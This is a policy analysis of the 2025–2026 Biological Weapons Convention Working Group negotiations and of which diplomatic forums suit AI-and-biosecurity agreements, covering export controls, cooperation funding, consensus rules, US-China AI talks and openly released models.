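|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Text agreed in formal session |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Text agreed formally or informally |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Text agreed formally or informally |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Text agreed in formal session |
| After the session of 17–21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Text agreed formally or informally |

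The last two figures count different things, so the gain in formally agreed text that week was probably smaller than it looks. The percentages also measure how much text is agreed, not how hard the rest will be to agree. In February delegates agreed to a paragraph enlarging the treaty's support unit but left the number of new staff blank. On 18 August they agreed that a body would make budget decisions for the cooperation mechanism, but not which one. Several paragraphs still have the words "by consensus" in brackets. Those two words hardly affect the percentage, but disagreement over them could prevent the whole report from being adopted.

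As of 4 December 2026, the group has five working days left. UNODA lists its tenth and last session for 7 to 11 December in Geneva, and the annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December.

### Which governments have objected

Before the August session, CBW Events reported that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft's direction and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers had met a week earlier and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But during the session, only the United States opposed a wider pool of donors for the cooperation fund, and only the United States did not join an agreement on geographical and gender balance among the scientific advisers.

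Each of the three governments has its own reasons. Russia wants a legally binding protocol with verification. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated this position in September 2026, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. He also said that some states' military biological work outside their own territory raised serious questions. In Geneva, Russia has pressed for the yearly reports to cover laboratories that do such work. Iran mainly wants access to equipment and technology that other countries refuse to sell. American delegates have opposed outside money, language on representation and anything that might let an international body judge export decisions.

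The dispute over the yearly reports shows that such differences can be settled. Delegates had argued for months over whether the text should list existing proposals for changing the reports. On 21 August Peru's facilitator offered a paragraph that balanced those changes against voluntary measures, such as inviting foreign experts to visit. Iran and the United States both asked for more time, and everyone accepted an updated version that afternoon.

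### Why an agreed paragraph binds nobody

Delegates have agreed to each paragraph *ad referendum*, which here means on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole report. If they don't, no state is held to the paragraphs it accepted.

On 18 August, Russia asked to return to a paragraph on the cooperation mechanism that delegates had already approved. Its delegate said that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Meyer refused because he would lose control of the meeting if every delegation reopened approved text, but he conceded that Russia could reopen the paragraph in December.

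Governments would concede much less without this practice, even though it sounds wasteful. India, for example, has said that the cooperation fund was originally going to be financed by members' compulsory dues, and that delegations switched to voluntary donations to seek consensus. A country that accepted this change in return for something else would want to withdraw its concession if it didn't get what it was promised.

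Because the group works by consensus, it could agree on 99% of a report and still have nothing to give the 2027 Review Conference. Ambassador Bencini warned on 21 August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would then be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the group, because nobody would repeat the work.

### Sanctions and refused exports

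CBW Events calls sanctions and export restrictions probably the hardest subject in the talks. An order for a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may fall under both Article III's ban on transfers and Article X's duty to share biology for peaceful purposes, and the treaty has no rule for weighing them. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state party interprets for itself what Article X covers and what counts as compliance.

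Members of the Australia Group share control lists and tell one another when they refuse an export license. If one member refuses to license a fermenter for an institute, another member should consult it before allowing essentially the same sale, because otherwise the buyer could go to another country.

Members of the Australia Group regard its export controls as a responsible way to carry out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). But to buyers in countries outside it, including Russia, China and Iran, it looks like a group of suppliers that can shut them out of a whole market based on evidence they never see. Iran and others argue that countries that have joined the BWC and accepted its ban should not face extra barriers from a smaller group they had no part in setting up.

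On 18 August, states disagreed over a paragraph that would have the cooperation mechanism consider obstacles to exchange, assess refused transfers and recommend ways to prevent refusals. Australia wanted to delete it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that an approval system needs "the option to deny" and that refusals concern the end user, not the country. Canada said that the BWC was not an export control regime. The United States, Japan and Spain also favoured deletion. The Netherlands could accept a discussion of obstacles without the part on refusals. Cuba, Venezuela, Togo and Belarus wanted to keep the paragraph. Cuba argued that states could not examine how Article X works without looking at what prevents it from working, and Belarus said that the text did not contradict states' sovereign rights.

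Sanctions, which the negotiators call unilateral coercive measures, can cut off most of a country's trade, whereas a refused licence affects one buyer and one order. Banks may then decline to handle payments even for medical supplies that the sanctions exempt. The United States has long imposed sanctions on several of the countries that wanted to keep the paragraph, so American delegates would be accepting international scrutiny of their own country's policy if they agreed to it.

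Meyer asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. India was a good choice because it is a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has long criticised export restrictions, and has belonged to the Australia Group since 2018. The two facilitators proposed that the cooperation mechanism's largest body, which would include every state party, serve as a forum for discussing opportunities and obstacles under the treaty. By 21 August delegates had rewritten a paragraph on restrictions and limitations on transfers to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said, and had agreed to it and one of its two sub-paragraphs. On 1 September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still listed transfer controls among the deeply contested issues.

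A forum that could discuss export refusals but not overturn them would be a reasonable outcome. The buyer's government could ask for an explanation there. The exporting state would need to be able to answer in general terms, because a full explanation might expose an intelligence source or show a dishonest buyer how to disguise the next order. Access to AI models could raise the same complaint. If an American developer refuses an Iranian virologist access to a protein-design model, Iran can call it a denied transfer under Article X, and the developer's government can call it prevention under Article IV.

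### Who may pay for cooperation

The cooperation and assistance mechanism would match countries that need help with countries or organisations that can offer it. An Advisory Group of all states parties would oversee the work, a Steering Group of 20 to 25 members would manage the programme, and a trust fund would pay for projects. A health ministry might apply to the fund, for instance, to train staff to review suspicious DNA orders. The October 2025 draft also recommends a network of laboratories for training and partnerships, and fellowships for students and teachers of biological security.

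Delegates disagree about who may donate to the fund. The draft would allow donations from states parties, UN agencies, regional organisations, foundations, universities and companies. More than twenty delegations spoke in favour of this on 18 August, including Ireland, Australia, Gambia, Pakistan and Colombia. Russia was also ready to accept it, but the United States objected to every donor that is not a state party.

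Russia's delegate asked the Americans to explain. They answered that money from outside governments would bring outside pressure, and that corporate donations would create "massive conflicts of interest". This concern is fair, because a company that sells AI models or synthetic DNA could hope that a donation would soften a future rule, or at least improve its reputation among the diplomats who might propose one.

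However, the draft already requires the states parties to approve each outside donor through a silence procedure, so a single objection would keep a company out. The American argument also doesn't justify refusing money from the European Union, which is not a state party and already helps pay for experts from developing countries to attend the talks. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. A rule that excluded companies with a commercial interest but allowed intergovernmental bodies would address most of the concern. CBW Events called the American reasons unclear and suggested that they might reflect a change in national policy.

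The second argument about money is over what donors would get in return. According to CBW Events, delegates in February 2026 discussed letting a donor observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10% of the fund's yearly target, or 20% if it was not a state. Supporters thought donors would be more willing to give if they could see how the group spent the money. By August the text would have let any state or donor attend and speak. Russia compared this to "buying seats", and Meyer complained that it amounted to "I pay, I go". South Korea, Sweden and Australia wanted to keep the meetings small and efficient. Samoa disagreed, because small states may not have the staff for a full seat but still need a say when the group discusses their projects. France offered to drop the right to speak but keep the right to make written submissions, which Australia thought it could support.

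During these arguments, delegates have paid little attention to whether the mechanism would raise any new money. CBW Events wrote in December 2025 that the fund would be a "paper exercise" if it only redirected money that donors would have spent anyway. It added that many of the proposed changes came from delegates who had clearly never worked on a development project.

### The powers of the annual meeting

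Between Review Conferences, the states parties meet for a few days each December. Delegates agree that this annual meeting should continue but disagree about what it may decide. Some want it to oversee both mechanisms, fill gaps and approve spending. Others, including Russia, want to leave substantive decisions to the Review Conference, which meets every five years.

The BWC supports the second view to some extent, since it provides for a review conference and doesn't mention annual meetings. A government that can send a full team to Geneva only once every five years may also worry about missing important decisions in between. But the practical case for deciding annually is strong. If the 2027 conference fails to appoint the scientific advisers, for example, their committee could have no members until 2032. States have dealt with such a failure before. When the 2016 Review Conference could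 not agree on a programme of work, it handed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020.

The annual meeting must adopt rules of procedure before it can discuss anything of substance, and Russia has blocked them since 2022 because it objects to how observers might take part. CBW Events reports that the meetings have therefore done little more than set the next year's calendar. Between the Review Conference and December 2025, states did not properly discuss the treaty's budget, efforts to bring in new members or the support unit's annual report. Giving the annual meeting more formal power would achieve little unless Russia also dropped its objection.

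### Consensus inside the new bodies

States also disagree about whether the new bodies should decide by consensus. Supporters say multilateral work depends on it, and that a small country would otherwise have no protection from the majority. Opponents say it would extend the present veto to everyday decisions. In February several delegates asked to remove the words "by consensus" from a sentence on how the Review Conference would choose the scientists' themes. They argued that the Working Group should not tell the conference how to decide. Keeping the words would also rule out the vote that the conference's rules allow as a last resort.

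The negotiations that failed in 2001 show the risk of requiring consensus. After the United States said that it could not accept any result, several delegations wanted the Ad Hoc Group to carry on without it. CBW Events reports that the need for consensus prevented this, and raises the question of whether the delegates now pressing for the rule know what their predecessors said about it at the time.

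The voting rule could sensibly depend on what a decision does. Consensus suits decisions that create new duties or let inspectors into a country, because they would have little effect on a state that rejected them. It suits routine matters much less well, such as replacing a committee member who has fallen ill or accepting a grant for a training course, because these do not affect any state's security. A large majority, perhaps two-thirds or three-quarters, could decide them. Governments that fear a gradual loss of control could ask for a written list of routine matters, which states would have to adopt by consensus.

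### The Tianjin guidelines

One of the smallest disputes, over a single verb, concerns the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, ten principles that Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership completed in 2021. The guidelines call on scientists and their institutions to obey the law, consider how others might misuse their research, train students and take care when publishing results. They are voluntary, and a university can use them to write its own code. They could be useful for AI because a code of conduct can apply to a researcher who trains a biological model in a country that has no law on the subject.

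In the October 2025 draft, states would "welcome" the guidelines as one of several useful models. By August 2026, "acknowledge" had replaced "welcome". The United States proposed deleting the whole sentence, and Russia disagreed. Iran suggested "take note", which in diplomatic language means little more than having seen the document. China's delegates recalled that an earlier text had used "endorse" and said they could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events recorded no agreement on the wording by the end of the week.

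The choice among these verbs affects how much credit China receives for a text named after a Chinese city, but it would not change what any scientist has to do. "Endorse" would let China present the guidelines as the common position of all the treaty's members. The United States appears unwilling to allow that, even though an American university helped write them. A simple compromise would be to list the guidelines alongside other codes without ranking any of them, but delegates have had trouble with lists elsewhere in the draft because each country wants its own initiative included.

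### Whether the two mechanisms have to move together

The science mechanism and the cooperation mechanism have been linked from the start. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025) says a promise to strengthen Article X was key to consensus at the 2022 Review Conference. Many developing countries see cooperation as their main benefit from the treaty, while many richer ones care more about scientific advice and security. Delegates have since kept the two texts parallel in small details. On 18 August, for example, Iran asked to reorder some cooperation paragraphs to match the science text, and nobody objected.

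People who want expert advice on AI quickly have good reason to see the link between the scientific panel and the cooperation mechanism as an obstacle. Delegates spent almost all of the last day of the December 2025 session on the cooperation mechanism. In August, the small group on science settled the dispute over reporting within a day, while the groups on sanctions and the trust fund moved more slowly. The scientific panel is therefore delayed until governments agree on who may donate to a fund that the panel doesn't need.

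Separating the scientific panel from the cooperation mechanism would probably not get the panel created any sooner. Any state that wanted the mechanism could block a report that offered only science, and would have little reason not to. States still disagree about the science text, and their dispute over consensus would remain even without a proposed fund. Linking the two also has practical value, because a country without trained staff and laboratories can do little with a scientific warning.

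The link is therefore better understood as a condition for agreement, but states have made it stricter than it needs to be. They have to create both mechanisms together, but they don't need matching paragraphs or an answer to every question about donors before either one can start. States could set up both in 2027, open the fund to contributions from states parties, which even the United States accepts, and decide on other donors later.

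That compromise is risky for developing countries. If the Netherlands and others held back their money until the EU could pay, the fund might open almost empty while the scientists were already at work. Developing countries could protect themselves by asking for firm pledges before the conference, or for a date by which states must settle the question of donors. Meyer has also told delegates that they may need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of the report into effect immediately. Otherwise, some measures might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032.

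### A small office and small delegations

The BWC has little capacity for new tasks and no international organisation of its own. Its Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, had three staff from its creation in 2006 until the 2022 conference added a fourth post. The treaty costs around $2 million a year, including meetings. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff and a yearly budget of more than €80 million, partly because it employs inspectors and had to check the destruction of declared stockpiles, work that the BWC's members have never given to anyone.

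The October 2025 version of the draft would give the unit many more tasks. The unit would train governments to prepare their yearly reports, improve the electronic system for submitting them, run an informal network of advisers, maintain a database of offers and requests for help, gather the views of scientists from every region, and support the two mechanisms. Some of the money would come from voluntary contributions, which may stop. The draft leaves the number of new staff blank, and the number delegates choose could therefore matter more than much of the text they have argued over.

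Some governments also have too few delegates. On 19 August 2026 Meyer announced seven groups of issues for discussion in parallel, and five of the groups met that day. Small groups made faster progress, but some delegations have only one person available most of the time and said privately that they could not follow everything. A small country's only delegate may have to choose between the discussions on sanctions and verification, then decide in the main hall whether to accept a text she first saw that morning. Her silence counts as agreement to a text her country had no part in drafting, but asking for more time delays everyone else.

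Larger countries have a different difficulty, because their diplomats usually change posts every few years and the people who negotiate a text are often not those who began it. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works in government. CBW Events estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the people in the room had received that training. The facilitators have continued to consult since August. A one-person delegation would gain most from seeing their proposed wording several days before the December session opens.

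## Whether large or small forums work better

A smaller forum is appealing when about 190 governments are negotiating and any one of them can block a text. James Lewis argues for one in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He published it on 31 August, ten days after the BWC Working Group's summer session closed, and he thinks the growing calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons ignore reality. He argues that an agreement needs a small number of parties that see the same threat and all want to deal with it, so the United Nations is the wrong place to begin. He adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI doesn't change this.

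### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

Lewis's model for a shared sense of threat is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear war, so they had a common reason to negotiate. AI has caused no comparable scare in biology, but the BWC didn't follow a scare either. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value, and in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical draft treaties. The two governments appeared to share a low opinion of the weapons, but the Soviet Union then violated the treaty, so its opinion was less firm than it looked.

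Nathan Paxton, who directs global biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also warns in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September 2026, that the United States and China could misread each other's intentions. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they interpret ambiguous signals than on facts, that they tend to assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives talk about denying China a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders may see that as a threat whatever Washington tells them, and may then reconsider what the United States intends to do with biology. If they expanded their own defensive biological research in response, American officials could easily mistake it for a weapons programme.

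Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have reasoned this way. But if he is right about how suspicion spreads, waiting for a shared sense of threat is risky, because each government may come to fear the other's laboratories before it fears a terrorist's. Talks could help create the common view that Lewis wants in place before talks start. That view already exists in part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, wrote that a non-state group with an AI-assisted biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries. He also doubted that China would make and keep strong commitments on AI safety.

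Chinese and American officials agreed on a dialogue about AI three weeks after Lewis claimed that China seemed unwilling to hold serious talks. His point about China's motives is stronger. In talks on conventional arms, he recalls, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own, and it might use talks on AI to slow American progress. A government can skew numerical limits, such as a cap on computing power, in its own favor, but it would be much harder to do that with a promise to screen DNA orders or to report an attempted attack.

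Recent evidence supports Lewis on the number of participants. After a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, scores of countries agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty and accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of blocking stronger language. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations. "Diplomats are very slow," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the BWC Working Group.

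However, the powers that activists blame would also have seats in any useful small forum. Two days earlier, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States had met in Shenzhen and promised in a joint declaration to talk about nuclear risks. Although only three countries took part, they set no date for the talks, and Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reluctant powers can easily stop an agreement in a large forum that works by consensus, but moving to a small forum wouldn't make them want one. Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to insist on joining any talks between Washington and Beijing, so his small group may grow.

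He is wrong that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. If the subway car refers to Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo, that attack used nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. He is right that most governments have strong reasons not to use disease as a weapon, since it may infect their own people, and Paxton agrees that such weapons are slow and unpredictable. But these reasons would do little to deter a group that doesn't care whom it infects, and such a group has the most to gain if AI can replace the experts it lacks.

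Lewis's premise that states find biological weapons unattractive also weakens his pessimism. Governments are most willing to give up weapons they don't want, so if he is right, Washington and Beijing would lose very little by agreeing to keep biological weapons from everyone else.

### Which countries each task needs

The economist Scott Barrett offers a better way to choose a forum than counting heads. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007) he sorts the goods that all countries share by how their efforts combine:

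- Some goods depend on the weakest member. No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox until the last one, Somalia, was free of it in 1977.
- Some depend on the best single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves all the others.
- Some depend on everyone's sum. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting helps equally, wherever it is.

Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Everyone receives 2 if the shared good depends on the weakest effort, 9 if it depends on the strongest effort, and 16 if it depends on the sum. A donor with three units of effort to add should give them to the weakest country in the first case and to the strongest in the second. In the third, it doesn't matter which country gets them.

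Here is how the main tasks in AI and biology fit.

| Task | What it mostly depends on | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | The weakest member | Every country with suppliers, above all those with the laxest rules |
| Threat assessment | The best single effort, if others believe it | A few strong scientific teams, with reviewers from rival and poorer countries |
| Safeguards on the most capable models | The weakest member of a small group | Countries that host the developers |
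| Outbreak detection | The sum, and the weakest member where an outbreak begins | All countries |

Partial screening can help, because a refusal can lead to an arrest, but a persistent buyer who faces no consequences would probably find a careless company even if 90% of companies screened their orders. An agreement among close allies would leave that buyer plenty of other companies to try.

A single country could pay for a threat assessment good enough to serve the whole world, but its rivals would be slow to believe it. A panel drawn from more countries does little to improve the laboratory work, but many more governments will act on the result.

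Lewis's preference for talks among a few countries best suits safeguards on the most capable general models. Two countries host most of the developers, and a promise from a hundred others would not change how those companies test their products. Outbreak detection, by contrast, benefits most from wide participation. A disease can start anywhere, each additional clinic that tests its patients gives all countries more information, and a gap in one country can delay warnings to the others by weeks.

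Large forums have to deal with countries' different priorities. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 members, in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the consultations, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, also discusses how differently governments in the Global South see the risks of AI. A forum of 193 countries will therefore spend much of its time on access to computers and training. That is a drawback for anyone who wants quick progress on biosecurity, but it also suggests a bargain. Richer countries could provide laboratory equipment and train staff, and the countries that receive this help could detect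 outbreaks and screen DNA orders, which the richer countries need them to do.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

When a safeguard depends on two countries, talks between them matter most. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Before the summit, NTI's head, Christine Wormuth, argued that it could reduce biological as well as nuclear risks (*NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*).

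Experts disagreed about what the talks were for. McGuire wanted agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The industry analyst Paul Triolo preferred a mechanism for managing crises. Officials have so far stayed closer to Triolo's idea, which requires less of both sides because neither has to slow its AI development to warn the other about an accident.

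On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents affecting national security, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. American export controls were not on the AI agenda. Trump and Xi approved this alert system at the White House later that week, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit put ceremony ahead of action.

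On 10 November Bessent was more specific, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the alert system was not yet working and that senior officials still mainly contacted one another directly.

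On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Three days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the leaders' meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that competition between the two countries did not affect this pledge (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military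 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The chip controls and the talks can coexist, since the two governments had kept export controls out of the AI discussions. But if Paxton is right, Chinese officials who hear an American offer of transparency in the same week as new limits on their computing power may judge American intentions more by the limits than by the offer.

None of the outcomes announced between May and November concerns biology. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the three presidents' statement. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and it contains nothing on biology or AI. Bessent's reported remarks cover testing, incidents and military decisions. People briefed on the preparations came closest to the subject, telling Reuters that some talks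 would deal with possible misuse of AI, which could include biological weapons. Officials may have discussed biology privately, but other governments can't rely on unpublished discussions.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had hoped for more from the September summit, saying beforehand that Trump and Xi might agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. *Silly* (2026), a blog post that relays his remark, objects that neither country could detect violations, because developers work behind closed networks. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the BWC, which both countries have joined and which, on the better reading, already forbids states to use AI this way. A joint statement confirming that reading would give them no new obligations and would settle a legal question that the Review Conferences haven't addressed.

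The alert system could also carry biological warnings, and companies already have some to pass on. Besides Anthropic's September report on blocked scientists, Google has described a user who tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon. If an American company traced a similar attempt to a laboratory in China, a warning could help the Chinese police stop someone acting alone, but it would reveal to a secret state programme how the company had detected the attempt. American officials would have to guess which case they faced before sending the warning, so the two governments might do better to begin with attempts by people outside both countries.

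### Accusations and unofficial talks

That guess would be difficult because the United States has openly questioned China's compliance with the BWC. In its yearly arms control reports, including the one from April 2024, the State Department has expressed concern about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. It also says that China had a biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that the United States can't establish whether China dismantled it as Article II requires.

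China denies ever having had such a programme, calls the American claims groundless and says it fully meets its obligations. Its diplomats have asked the United States to explain the work at Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland that once housed the American weapons programme, and at American-supported laboratories abroad. They also point out that the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001.

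Outsiders can't settle this from public evidence, since toxin research may serve a weapon or a treatment. Two-country talks are a poor place to resolve it, because each side is both accuser and judge. Lewis gives an example of a government acting on its own evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan based on satellite images and soil samples, and the evidence later looked weak. He describes the factory as a suspected biological weapons plant, but American officials had accused it of making an ingredient of nerve gas. A small forum can stop an accusation from turning into a crisis, but third countries will accept a finding only if the investigators come from outside both governments.

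Experts who don't represent their governments can discuss such matters with less at stake. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. The wider dialogue includes experts from 13 countries and is open to others. During 2025, its working group on AI and biology met specialists at the BWC in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The group aimed to propose ways to address the gravest risks without holding back useful technology more than necessary.

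Unofficial meetings are cheap, and they keep people in touch when official talks stop. Participants can also check whether a phrase such as "serious biological incident" means the same thing in Chinese and English before diplomats argue over it. Their recommendations have no effect until a government adopts them, and Chinese or Russian participants may be less free than Americans to disagree with their government's position. The testers who meet under NTI and Concordia AI probably have the most useful scope for such work, because it is narrow enough for both sides to check each other's reasoning.

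### Other places to start

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes it, along with the BWC, as part of the wider legal regime against these weapons. More than 140 states have joined the protocol, including Egypt, Israel and Syria, the main absentees from the BWC. States could issue a short declaration that the ban applies regardless of AI's role in making the weapon. They wouldn't need to reopen the text or wait for a BWC Review Conference, and the UN Secretary-General already has a procedure for investigating alleged use, which the General Assembly created in the 1980s to uphold the protocol.

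But such a declaration would do little about the present danger. The protocol covers only the use of weapons in war between states, so it doesn't apply to terrorists or to a state that is still designing a weapon. Some countries joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind, and not all have withdrawn that reservation. The protocol is worth reaffirming, particularly for the three countries outside the BWC, but a new agreement on AI would need a different foundation.

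Groups of like-minded states can move faster. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Participants in a Brookings discussion that month noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some feared that rival groupings would divide the field into two camps.

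For biosecurity, a better model would be a group that any country can join by adopting its members' practices. The members might require their laboratories to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, wherever those suppliers are. A Chinese or Brazilian company could then qualify by its own conduct, without its government joining an alliance. The Paris call is also open to new supporters, but requires less of them. The biosecurity group would become somewhat slower as it grew, though its founders could write the technical rules before others joined.

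The G20 is between the largest and smallest forums in size, with 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union as members. It includes China, India, Russia and the United States, and its finance ministers can raise money. In 2022 it launched the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff in poorer countries. The fund could also pay for DNA screening, whose costs recur every year. But the G20 decides by consensus and can't bind its members, and most of the countries with the weakest surveillance are represented only through the African Union.

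The G20's prospects also depend on which country holds the presidency. The United States holds it in 2026 and planned the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December near Miami, at the same time as the BWC's annual meeting in Geneva. It announced in late 2025 that it would concentrate on deregulation, energy supplies and new technology, which leaves little room for shared rules on AI. Trump also said that he would not invite South Africa, which has some of the best disease laboratories on the continent. Britain takes over in 2027 and has promised to make AI central to its presidency, so it could propose funding for screening and outbreak detection even if the United States still rejects regulation.

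Any of these forums would benefit from what the German Marshall Fund essay calls operational biosecurity diplomacy. Governments would routinely include specialists in biology and emerging technology in their diplomatic and security work, instead of consulting them only when a text is nearly finished. This could be done within existing institutions. The specialists would help with technical questions that delegates may face, such as whether a proposed definition of "hazardous model" covers a hospital's software.

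Lewis would be wary of this, because he warns that negotiations may turn into seminars if people from outside government take part as equals. He is right about company executives who would be negotiating their own regulation, but a scientist who advises a delegation and can't vote or sign isn't taking part as an equal. In 1958 experts from Eastern and Western countries met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, which gave governments a technical basis for negotiating a test ban. The meeting shortened the argument about physics, but governments still had to argue about whether they could trust each other. New data soon led American officials to doubt part of the experts' conclusion, and a limited treaty took another five years. A poorer country whose mission has only one diplomat can't bring a scientist as well unless a donor pays.

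### What openly released models do to a small agreement

An agreement among a few states on how their companies guard a model can work only while those companies control the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the success of an agreement between the United States and China depends on the actions of everyone who has downloaded a copy, some of whom can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

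Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which one of them, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. American safeguards therefore protect people only from models that are more capable than the open ones. In May 2026 American officials estimated that DeepSeek, the leading Chinese developer, was about eight months behind the best American companies. If the gap is similar in biology, which nobody has shown, American restrictions alone would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by less than a year.

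A two-country agreement could still help if it applied before release. Each government could require its developers to test a model for hazardous biological abilities, with the outer filters removed, before publishing the weights. Developers could still publish the models that passed, probably the great majority. They could keep the weights of those that failed private and offer access through their own servers. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as failure and show each other that the tests took place, but they wouldn't have to exchange the test questions.

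China would give up more than the United States. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China has helped other countries build AI capacity more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. They also saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons, so China may have less to give up than it did a year ago. Universities in Nairobi or Dhaka that rely on free models would also lose something, despite having no part in the decision. If the two powers kept the failing models to themselves and offered those universities nothing, the agreement would look like a cartel, and other governments would have a good reason to pay for an open alternative.

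A single developer outside a small agreement might soon be able to release the kind of model that its members had held back. Companies in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish model weights, and training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper each year. The agreement could begin with two members, but it would have to plan from the start to admit others. The members could set a threshold of biological ability and invite any country whose developers' models reach it to join on the same terms as the founders.
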